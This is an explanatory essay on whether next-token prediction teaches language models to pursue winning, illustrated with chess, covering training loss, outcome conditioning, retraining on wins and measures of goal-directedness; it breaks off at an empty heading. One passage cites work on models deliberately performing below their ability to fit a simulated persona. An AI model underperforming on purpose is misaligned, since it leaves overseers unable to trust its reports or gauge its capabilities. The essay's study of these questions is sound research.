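# Does next-token prediction teach language models to play to win?

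## Predicting a move and choosing a move

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or, in the record of a chess game, a few characters of a move. Developers build the model by adjusting it until it predicts a large amount of recorded text well. Some of that text records games in which most of the players were trying to win. Given the moves so far in a game, the trained model can supply the next one, often a good one.

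The model may have acquired the players' aim of winning, or it may only continue a game the way similar players would, which usually looks the same. The question matters beyond chess because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue a goal by whatever means work, and we would like to know whether imitating people who have goals is enough to produce such a system. Most of the evidence comes from chess because a computer can calculate how strong a move was.

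### What the training measures

Pre-training, the first stage of building a model, comes down to making one number small. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the standard account. The number is the next-token loss:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t in the recorded text, and p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. The sum runs over the whole text. With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of 100% adds nothing to the loss L, one assigned 50% adds 0.69, and one assigned 1% adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps to lower L.

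Winning does not in itself lower the loss L. A game record usually contains the result, but the result is just a few more tokens to predict, and correctly predicting a defeat lowers L as much as correctly predicting a victory.

Pre-training also doesn't show a model what would have happened if its preferred move had been played instead of the recorded one. Suppose that halfway through a recorded game, the model puts most of its probability on a move that gives away the queen, but the human player castled. The loss for that token is high. The training program then goes on to the next token with castling in the context and the queen still on the board. Jurafsky and Martin use the term teacher forcing for this practice of always giving the model the correct history and never its own guess.

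When a language model plays a game, each move it makes becomes part of the context for its next one, whereas in training the context comes from recorded text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) treats this mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias, as a serious defect because a model that drifts away from the recorded text reaches contexts its training didn't cover, and its output degenerates. The problem is probably milder in chess, since human game records contain many blunders and the moves people played after them.

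### After pre-training

Pre-training produces a base model, which does little besides extend text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

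That further training is called post-training. Instruction tuning applies the same loss L to a smaller, chosen collection of instructions and good responses. It is the most common kind of supervised fine-tuning, which means more next-token training on selected examples, and it changes whose text the model imitates. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, something scores the answer, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. This is the first stage of training in which the model's own output affects what it learns.

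The score may come from a second model that predicts what people prefer, or from a program that checks whether the answer is right. The second method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The result of a chess game is very easy to verify. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lambert estimates that post-training took about 5% of the total computing for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous. Developers have since begun to use a good deal more computing for post-training.

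Downes (2026) quotes Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess systems. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other picks the move with the highest probability of winning, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second system a next-move predictor, and Downes adds that today's language models belong in the same category as that system. This is a fair description of how developers now train them. But rewarding a model for mathematics and programming does not by itself teach it to pick winning chess moves, and a base model has had no rewards at all.

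### Chess records, ratings and engines

Most chess games in a training corpus are in Portable Game Notation, or PGN, a plain text format from 1993. A short invented game looks like this:

```
[Event "Club game"]
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "1240"]
[BlackElo "1190"]

1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0
```

The lines in brackets are headers, and many records lack some of them. In the moves, a capital letter stands for a piece (B for bishop, N for knight, Q for queen), a letter and number give the square it moves to, "x" marks a capture and "#" marks checkmate. "1-0" means White won. The headers come first, so a model that reads from left to right processes the ratings and the result before any moves.

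The ratings are Elo ratings, computed from results against other rated players. If A's rating exceeds B's by d points, A's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. An Elo rating summarises only results, so two players can reach the same rating in quite different ways.

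Stockfish is a chess program, far stronger than any human, that searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. Researchers use it as an opponent, often weakened to a set level, and to judge how much a move gained or lost.

### The 70/30 position

After White's third move in the sample game, White threatens mate by taking the pawn on f7 with the queen. A natural reply for Black is knight to f6, which brings out a piece and attacks the queen, but it allows the mate. The pawn move g6 looks less natural, but it blocks the queen and leaves Black with a fine position.

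Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 games between players of modest skill that reach this position (the figures are invented). In 700 of them, Black moved the knight and won only 10% of those games, all after White missed the mate. In the other 300, Black played g6 and won 60% of the time.

Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state that a model given enough cases of the same context with different continuations learns the distribution of those continuations. If the model gives the knight move probability q and g6 the rest, its average loss here is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which reaches its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7. A model that put 99% on g6, the good move, would have an average loss of 3.23, and pre-training would shift it back towards the knight move. The best possible predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies, so it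 gives the losing move 70%.

A further rule must turn those probabilities into a move, and it is usually adjusted with a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower values make the most likely token more probable. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, that token goes from 44% to 59% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 95% at 0.1. Near zero, the program picks the most likely token every time.

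Applied to the position above, and assuming that the rest of the game goes as it did in the records, this gives:

| How Black's move comes about | Plays g6 | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated predictor, temperature 1 | 30% | 25% |
| Calibrated predictor, temperature 0.5 | 16% | 18% |
| Calibrated predictor, temperature near zero | 0% | 10% |
| Player who compares the chances of winning | 100% | 60% |

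Lowering the temperature hurts here because the majority is wrong. It helps when the majority is right, which is one reason low temperature can raise a model's playing strength.

The predictor's 70/30 split depends on the context, because it plays like the people the context suggests. If the headers gave both players ratings of 2700, hardly anyone in the matching records would fall for the mate, and g6 would be close to certain. A header recording a win for Black would also shift the odds.

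### What "plays to win" could mean

The phrase could describe at least three different facts about a model:

- It wins often against opponents of known strength.
- Its choice follows the winning move. It plays the winning move even when most people would play something else, and if a small change to the position makes a different move win, its choice changes as well.
- It represents the likely result of the game somewhere in its internal activity, and uses that to choose.

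A high win rate is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest evidence of a model's aims, because a perfect imitator of grandmasters would beat nearly everybody just by imitating them.

Testing whether a model's choice follows the winning move requires positions where the usual move and the winning move differ. Judging aims by behaviour is an old idea, and chess was an early example. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) observed that a person's best hope against a good chess computer was to work out the most rational move given the goals of chess and expect the computer to play it, whether or not it "really" had desires. This method works for a program built to win. In the 70/30 position it would predict g6, which would usually be wrong for a calibrated predictor, while counting the games would give that predictor's move frequencies exactly.

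*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimises some score, with more or less competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its goal-directedness is 0.19, and if it always does so, the value is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

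This measure is hard to apply to chess models. It compares the model with random play, but the alternative to rule out is that the model plays what people play. It also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. For the same reason, if we count only the two moves, the predictor at near-zero temperature gets the maximum score for goal-directedness with respect to winning, although it always plays the move that usually loses. MacDermott and colleagues point out this property and suggest a correction. Even with the correction, a single position is weak evidence, because a model that plays from habit and one that aims to win may well choose the same move.

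A model might well represent who is ahead just because this helps it to predict, since players who are losing resign or take risks. Researchers therefore have to find the representation and then show that changing it changes the move. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, did both for a different kind of goal. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, programming tasks with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. Using 122 of its attention heads (components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones), they could identify the next step over 90% of the time, three tokens before the code for it began. When they copied the signal from the token just before the code began into a half-written program in another language, the model carried out the same step 96% of the time.

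The model kept re-reading its goal from the instructions as it wrote, and did not seem to carry the goal along. When Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced what a wider set of 250 attention heads read there with a different task, the model followed the substitute about 94% of the time. This is about the best current evidence of an internal goal, but the prompt stated that goal, and a bare list of chess moves contains no such instruction to re-read.

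### Losing without lacking the aim

The 700 players who put their knight on f6 were presumably trying to win but did not see the mate. A losing move is therefore poor evidence that a model is not playing to win, because a lack of skill would explain the move equally well.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to separate a model's ability from its use of that ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available abilities towards a given goal, and compute it as (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀). R is how well the model did, R₀ is how well random choices would do, and R* is how well the model would have done if it had fully used its abilities. A model that fully uses its abilities therefore scores 1, even if those abilities are weak. They estimate R* by testing the parts of a task one at a time.

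Their tasks involved stacking blocks whose heights the model could measure only with some error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they were capable of. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower. These models are old now, but the same method could clearly be used in chess. A researcher could ask the model separately what White can play after knight to f6. If the model finds the mate but still moves the knight there in a game, inability to see the mate is no longer a good explanation for the move.

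However, Everitt and colleagues' test assumes that the model understands how the parts of a task fit together. If it doesn't, a failure to plan looks like a lack of effort. They also measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal given in the prompt, while the question about base models is whether they have a goal that nobody stated.

### Whether anyone can measure an aim

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this whole line of work rests on a mistake. In their view, goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a measurement shows only how well some formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

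Part of their case is that behaviour that fits one description of a goal usually fits many. A mouse that heads for cheese may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also object that the formula from MacDermott and colleagues treats the agent as alone in its environment. If two mice compete in the grid, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the computation soon becomes intractable. They argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different systems, or even one system, can realise the same goal in many ways, and because part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system. As an illustration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

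The objection about descriptions seems right, and it applies to chess. Winning goes together with capturing pieces and attacking the king, so a model that favors captures will pass many tests of whether it plays to win. Good tests need positions where capturing or attacking is not the way to win. The problem of the second agent is less serious than it sounds, since an experimenter can fix the opponent, say Stockfish at one setting, and treat it as part of the environment. The experiment is the weakest part because it compared the raw weights of separately trained networks, which can do the same job with very different weights. The usual probe has a much easier task, since it is a simple classifier that reads some fact from the activity of one network while it runs.

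Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. That may be enough for chess. "It plays what wins" and "it plays what such players play" predict different moves in many positions, so researchers can count how often each prediction is right without deciding whether goals are objective.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, accept that behaviour alone is not enough and try to supplement it. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with the whole map given as text. The share of steps that were optimal fell as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect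 if the goal determined the steps rather than some quirk of layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps went towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal, the model took the one with the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt did not always override this association. If they are right, the model faced the same conflict as in the 70/30 position, between a habit learned from the record and the move that serves the goal.

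Looking inside the model, the researchers also tested whether wrong steps came from a wrong picture of the grid. A probe correctly identified what was in each square about 70% of the time, and it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the steps that were wrong on the real map, 58% were right on the probe's map. This is consistent with a model heading for the goal with an imprecise idea of where things are, although some of these matches must be luck because there are only four directions to choose from. The causal evidence is weaker, because overwriting the model's internal activity changed its steps only when the researchers did it in every layer at once. They therefore cannot yet say that the model uses this map to choose its steps.

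GPT-OSS-20B also had a good deal of post-training and was given the goal in its prompt, so next-token prediction alone does not explain its success with locked doors, though it might explain the model's tendency to go for useless keys.

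## What theory says about predictors that imitate winners

Most game records come from people trying to win, and there are two main arguments about what a model learns by predicting them. One is that a model can't predict these players well without modelling their goals, so learning to predict them well also leads to goal-directed play. The opposing argument is that the next-token loss doesn't reward moves for their results, so it gives the model no goal of its own. Both arguments are mostly sound, and they conflict less than they seem to.

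### Modelling the players

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text involves modelling people's aims. He uses a standard picture from philosophy, in which people have beliefs about the world and desires about how it should turn out, and form intentions that lead to actions, including writing. Language models are trained only on the writing, but Andreas claims that they sometimes infer part of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these inferences shape the text they generate.

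His own experiment uses an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and never mentions that author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network produced, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% a type B author and 36% only a type O author, close to the equal mix in the data. A probe of the network's activity at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A propositions 89% of the time.

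This carries over to chess. The first ten moves of a game are evidence of how strong the players are, and their strength affects what they play next, so a good predictor should estimate it. Unlike chess players, though, the authors in the experiment have no goals and only list what they believe.

The example in Andreas's survey that comes closest to involving a goal is a test on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The model evidently had knowledge that it didn't use by default, and it used some of that knowledge when the prompt described an author who wanted to be right.

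Unlike truthfulness, winning is a goal that almost everyone in the records shares. A predictor benefits from tracking whatever varies between authors, such as skill or style. But a goal that hardly varies can become part of how the network maps positions to moves, with no separate representation that a probe could find or a prompt could switch off.

Andreas also points out that a network does a fixed amount of computation per token, while planning programs can search through branching possibilities for as long as they need. A model could therefore correctly infer that White is a grandmaster who wants to win and still be unable to calculate the grandmaster's move. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computation before choosing a move, but ordinary game records don't include those steps.

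Even with unlimited computation, a predictor would still reproduce the players' mistakes. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) uses the same picture of beliefs and desires to show that people's actions match the world only if they have little bias in what they believe and how they act on it. In the 70/30 position, most players have a false belief, and an accurate predictor copies the move that follows from it.

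### The simulator view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, accept that a model can produce goal-directed behaviour but deny that the goals belong to the model. They call a base model, together with the procedure that draws tokens from it, a simulator, and they call the characters it produces simulacra. In their account, a simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals, as a character in a play does, but the simulator has none.

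Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain how language models play characters. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A language model also gives consistent answers, but if the user regenerates the final reveal several times, the model will sometimes name different objects that all fit those answers, so it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way, with the model keeping a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far and each new token narrowing it.

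One could try something similar in chess by stopping a game at move 15 and having the model play on from there twenty times. A model drawing on a mixture of players might attack the king in some games and trade queens in others, whereas a person with a plan would mostly stick to it. This would be weak evidence on its own, since several plans may be equally good.

The main reason to deny that a base model has goals is teacher forcing. Pre-training never plays out the model's own moves, so it can't favour weights whose moves lead to wins over weights whose moves lead to losses. For the same reason, it can't favour weights whose moves make the future easier to predict, a goal people sometimes attribute to predictors. Steering games into simple positions would make prediction easier, but the model's moves don't affect the games it sees in pre-training.

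This removes the obvious reason to expect an aim, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to recorded text, and very different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. If every record came from perfect players, a network that calculated the winning move and a network that had memorised the players' habits could reach the same loss. On human records, their losses would differ in positions like the 70/30 one. How either network would behave in positions unlike any in the records is an empirical question.

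The distinction between an agent and a system playing one matters for how a model plays, even though Shanahan and colleagues concede that it "starts to look a little moot" once the role-play affects the world, for example through email. A simulator should play worse when the context suggests a weak player, which a system that aims to win has no reason to do. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* describes this kind of behaviour outside chess, with models performing below their ability to fit the persona they simulate.

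The simulator view also applies better to some models than to others. Shanahan and colleagues focus mainly on base models, which *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes as prone to drift between voices and personalities. The paper argues that today's assistants, which developers have fine-tuned towards a stable character, are harder to see as a mere patchwork of human patterns.

The two arguments are therefore compatible on the main point, which is that a predictor can contain a detailed model of people who try to win, and generate their moves, even though its training never favoured winning. Neither argument establishes how well this imitation works when somebody wants the predictor to win.

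### Asking a predictor for a win

The simplest way to get winning moves out of a predictor is outcome conditioning. The context states that the game ended in a win for the player to move, and the predictor gives the moves it expects in such games. Bayes' rule determines what a perfect predictor will answer. The probability that a player makes a certain move and goes on to win can be written in two ways:

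p(move | position) × p(win | position, move) = p(win | position) × p(move | position, win)

Since p(win | position) is the same for every move, dividing by it gives

p(move | position, win) ∝ p(move | position) × p(win | position, move)

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive the general version, with any score in place of a win, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022). *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses this version. Both factors on the right describe the people in the records. One is how often they played the move, and the other is how often those who played it went on to win, given all the mistakes they made later.

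In the 70/30 position, the weights are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the knight move and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the pawn move g6, so conditioning on a win raises the probability of g6 from 30% to 72%. Black's chance of winning rises from 25% to 46%.

Suppose instead that the knight move is a milder mistake, winning 30% of the time while g6 wins 80%. The weights become 0.21 and 0.24, and the share of g6 rises only to about 53%. The gap between the win rates is 50 percentage points in both cases, but the formula depends on their ratio, which has fallen from 6 to about 2.7. In most chess positions the ratio between reasonable moves is close to 1, so conditioning on a win filters out gross blunders but does little about smaller mistakes. For example, if 30% of players choose a move that wins 55% of the time and the rest choose one that wins 50%, conditioning on a win raises the better move's share to just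 32%.

### The three-cards game

Conditioning on a win can even favour the wrong move. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so that is the best strategy. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and a player who starts with a diamond but later chooses a heart always loses.

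Suppose a predictor has learned from players who choose at random, so the eight possible sequences are equally common. Three diamonds always wins, the four sequences that begin with a heart win half the time, and the other three lose. On average, eight games therefore produce three wins, two of which begin with a heart. A perfect predictor conditioned on a win will start with a heart two times out of three.

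The predictor models the data correctly, since most random players who start with a diamond then ruin their chances. But after a diamond, the conditioned predictor would play two more diamonds with certainty, because that is the only winning continuation. It chooses its first card as though a less competent player were going to choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

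In chess, for example, a sound sacrifice might need five accurate follow-up moves. If most of the club players who tried it made a mistake and lost, conditioning on a win will make the predictor less likely to play the sacrifice, even if the predictor would have found all five moves.

Conditioning still helps in the card game, where random players win 3/8 of their games and the conditioned predictor wins 2/3. Lowering the temperature to near zero would reduce the predictor's win rate to 1/2, because it would then always start with a heart.

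### Retraining on wins

The incoherence shrinks if the predictor learns from its own games. In each round, it plays while conditioned on a win, then trains on only the games it won. In six games of the card game, the conditioned predictor starts with a diamond twice and wins both, and starts with a heart four times and wins two. Half of its wins now begin with a diamond. From then on, the odds of starting with a diamond double every round, because a diamond wins twice as often as a heart.

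| Data the predictor learned from | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/3 | 67% |
| Its own wins, one round | 1/2 | 75% |
| Its own wins, two rounds | 2/3 | 83% |
| Its own wins, three rounds | 4/5 | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy. They assume that the game has a fixed starting position, a fixed number of turns, and finitely many positions and moves. They also assume that the result is either a win or nothing and depends only on the last position and move. Finally, they assume that players choose each move based only on the current position, and that the original players gave every move some probability in every position.

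The proof begins with a game of one move. After k rounds, the probability of a move is proportional to its original probability times the kth power of its chance of winning, so the probability of every move except the best ones shrinks toward zero as k grows. For longer games, the proof works backwards from the last move. That move improves regardless of how the players got there, so the move before it leads to a reliable finish, and so on back to the start. In the 70/30 position, if the rest of the game stayed as it was in the records, a second round would raise the probability of g6 from 72% to 94%.

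Equally good moves keep their original proportions throughout this process, so even the optimal policy at the end has some of the original players' habits.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. It treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment and assumes that the predictor learns the new distribution perfectly in every round. It also requires every move to have a nonzero probability, but a move with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't turn up in a realistic number of games. At a temperature near zero, for example, a card-playing predictor that always starts with a heart would keep doing so forever, since all its wins would start that way.

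More importantly, retraining on wins is a simple form of reinforcement learning, and pre-training includes nothing like it. The theorem suggests that such retraining can turn a predictor into a player, but it doesn't show that prediction alone does so.

Douglas and colleagues also tried retraining on tic-tac-toe. They trained a 2.68-million-weight transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on all 255,168 possible games. They then had it play against an opponent who moved at random, and trained it further on those games in batches of 10,000. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

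| Model | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not conditioned | 0.57 | 0.33 | n/a |
| Conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.5 |
| After one round of retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.0 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.6 |

The scores rose as predicted, though the second round added very little. The model also improved at moving second, even though it always moved first in the games used for retraining.

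Incoherence, measured as the divergence between the model's moves with and without conditioning on a win, did not fall. Douglas and colleagues note that their theory guarantees a fall only in the limit, so two rounds can't refute it. But the experiment doesn't show that reduced incoherence caused the better scores. The model may just have learned more about beating a random opponent.

The unconditioned model was also an unusually bad starting point. It scored 0.57, well below the roughly 0.65 that a player who moves first and picks squares at random scores against a random opponent. The likely reason is that a list of all possible games contains each game once. An immediate win ends the game, so only one game on the list continues from that position with the winning move. If the first player passes up a win on their third mark, each alternative move can lead to up to 24 different games. An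 accurate predictor of this list will therefore usually miss an immediate win. Conditioning on a win only partly corrects this, because many of the longer games also end in wins. Human players take a win when they see it, so human records should be a much better starting point.

### When a model's own moves count as evidence

Incoherence concerns a model's future moves, but a different problem arises from the moves it has already made. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this problem in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model that learns from records of the expert sees only which box the expert opened and what was inside, which was always the prize.

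The model predicts the expert well. But when it has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize will be inside, although the true chance is 50%. It wrongly treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They argue that a model should treat its own actions as interventions, which can change what happens next but reveal nothing about hidden facts that were already settled.

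They also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it treats this pull as the expert's, the odds that arm 3 is best, rather than any other given arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The missing payout divides those odds by 3, so overall they double, and the imitator becomes more confident in arm 3 despite the failure.

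Arm 1 was the best, but in one run of 20 rounds this imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five payouts. In another run it settled mostly on arm 2, and in a third it happened to settle on arm 1. An imitator that learned only from the payouts tried more arms early on and pulled arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds in each of its three runs.

This problem can arise in chess even though both players see the whole board. Ortega and colleagues agree that it shrinks when the observations reveal what the expert knew, but a game record leaves out what the players had calculated or prepared at home. A grandmaster who gives up a rook usually has a follow-up. If a model gives up a rook because people often do so in similar positions, it will predict later moves as if the sacrifice were evidence that a follow-up exists. A randomly sampled blunder may also make the model's next moves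 worse, because the game then looks like the work of a weak player.

Conditioning on a win doesn't help with this. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action, so a predictor that treats the stated win as evidence will infer hidden facts that nobody has established. More records of the same kind don't help either. Their remedy is for an expert to follow the model's own games and show at each step what the expert would have done. They consider it an open problem to learn the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone.

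Douglas and colleagues found that the model's own successes and failures can take the place of the expert. They built a padlock game in which the player flips one of 15 switches each turn. The first ten digits of the code were always the same and the last five were random, but the experts in the training data knew the whole code. A small transformer trained on these games could learn the ten fixed digits. It also learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished with the last five switches, which doesn't hold for a player who is guessing.

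To measure delusion, the researchers compared the model's forecast that the lock would open with the true probability. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after further training on the model's own attempts, with the failures labelled as such. The model's success rate at finding the code barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, while a model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time. Almost all of the skill came from imitating the experts, and feedback mainly corrected the model's overconfidence.

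### Luck and long games

Researchers had built working systems on outcome conditioning before most of this criticism appeared. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the best known, the Decision Transformer, on sequences that repeat three elements: the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken. Users enter a high target in place of the reward still to come, then subtract each reward from the target as the system earns it.

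In their simplest demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on random walks through a small network of points. When they conditioned it on the highest possible return, it produced the shortest paths to the goal. A model trained to imitate can therefore do much better than the typical player it imitates.

One experiment compared the system with the same network trained without the target on four Atari games. On a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, the target raised the score from 139 to 268 in Breakout and from 85 to 106 in Pong. It made no real difference in Qbert, where the system scored 15 with the target and 17 without it, while a conventional reinforcement learning method scored 104.

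The target helped more when the records were more varied. In a simulated task with a hopping robot, records from an agent that was still learning contained both bad and good attempts, and the target raised the score from 28 to 83. With records from one mediocre policy, the target raised the score only from 64 to 68, and for two other simulated robots the score fell slightly. This is expected from the formula, because reweighting can't find good play that isn't in the records. Chen and colleagues also tried plain imitation of only the best-scoring part of the data, and on most tasks this did about as well as the Decision Transformer.

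Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when the method is sure to find the best policy. Actions must have predictable results, the records must contain the target score, and the target must be the best score one can actually achieve from the starting position. If the results are only nearly predictable, the guarantee weakens, and the shortfall can be as large as

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance that an action has an unexpected result, α is the share of records that reach the target and H is the number of steps. A small amount of luck therefore does a lot of damage if few records reach the target.

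One of their examples shows why. A safe action always scores 0.9, while a gamble scores 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0 (the 10% is illustrative, as they leave the probability general). Players in the records chose each equally often. Every record with a score of 1 contains the gamble, so a predictor given a target of 1 always gambles and scores 0.1 on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a similar example and stresses that even infinite data wouldn't fix the problem.

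A target of 0.9 would solve the problem here, but sometimes no target does. Suppose a good action wins 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, and players in the records chose the good one only 10% of the time. Conditioning on a win then gives each action a probability of 50%.

The rules of chess involve no luck, but a player can't be sure how the opponent will reply. Suppose Black can either force a draw or set a trap that wins one time in ten and otherwise loses. All of Black's wins from this position contain the trap, so a predictor conditioned on a win will set it every time. It will score 0.1 on average, while the draw would score 0.5. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether Black needs a win or just the best expected score.

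Imitating winners can fail in long games even when no luck is involved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game whose better opening leads to larger rewards, but the recorded players collected them only one time in ten. The worse opening leads to smaller rewards, which the players collected half the time. Most of the records that reached any moderate target score therefore began with the worse opening. The better opening is more common only among records that reached a very high score, and finding even one of those takes about 10^(H/2) games of H steps each, or ten billion games when H is 20.

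Outcome conditioning is limited because it uses the results of whole games. If one set of players handles openings well and another handles endgames well, a method that evaluates individual positions can combine their strengths. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that outcome conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. Ordinary chess has plenty of recorded wins, but games in which the winner played well from beginning to end are rare.

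### Predicting the opponent

In all of these methods, the predictor imitates the player. A predictor can instead forecast the opponent's moves, while a separate rule chooses the best reply. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) analyse this arrangement for repeated games such as rock-paper-scissors. The aim of winning is explicit here because the rule that chooses the reply contains the payoffs, so the predictor doesn't need an aim.

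One measure of a player's success is regret, which is how much better the player would have done per round by always taking the single action that turned out best. If the opponent behaves like the opponents in the training data, the best reply to an accurate prediction has an expected regret of zero or less. But an opponent who sets out to exploit the predictor can make the player's regret large. Suppose the player scores by matching the opponent's 0 or 1, and the predictor always gives 1 a probability of one third. The player will always answer 0, so an opponent who always plays 1 will win every round, even though the player would have won every round by always answering 1.

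Mohri and colleagues show that any predictor with access to the whole history can avoid this with almost no loss of accuracy. The modified predictor behaves like the original until its regret is larger than bad luck would explain, then predicts from how often the opponent has played each action so far. The reply rule also has to include a little randomness, because a determined opponent can exploit a completely predictable player.

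The repair is sometimes impossible for a predictor whose context covers only a limited number of recent moves. Recent moves from a familiar opponent can be identical to those from a hostile one, so the predictor has to treat the two alike. Giving the repaired predictor a longer context than the original solves this.

Mohri and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that predicted sequences of 1,024 zeros and ones. In the training data, a third of the digits were ones in the first half and two thirds in the second. On such sequences, the original and repaired models both had regret of about −0.16. Regret is negative here because a player who guesses zero in the first half and one in the second is right two thirds of the time, while any fixed answer is right half the time. Across eight kinds of sequence, most of them unlike the training data, the repaired model never had substantial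 regret.

On the original data, its next-token probabilities differed from those of ordinary models by 0.02 to 0.03 on average, while two ordinary models trained from different random starting points differed by 0.016. A difference that small would barely change the loss on ordinary records, so a developer could hardly tell from the loss alone which of these models could cope with an opponent trying to beat it.

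## Models trained on nothing but game records

Theory doesn't settle how well a plain predictor plays. The most direct way to find out is to train a model on game records alone, so that its moves can't be due to instructions, chess books or rewards. Some models trained this way play better than anyone whose games they learned from, which at first sight suggests that they have learned to try to win.

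### ChessFormer

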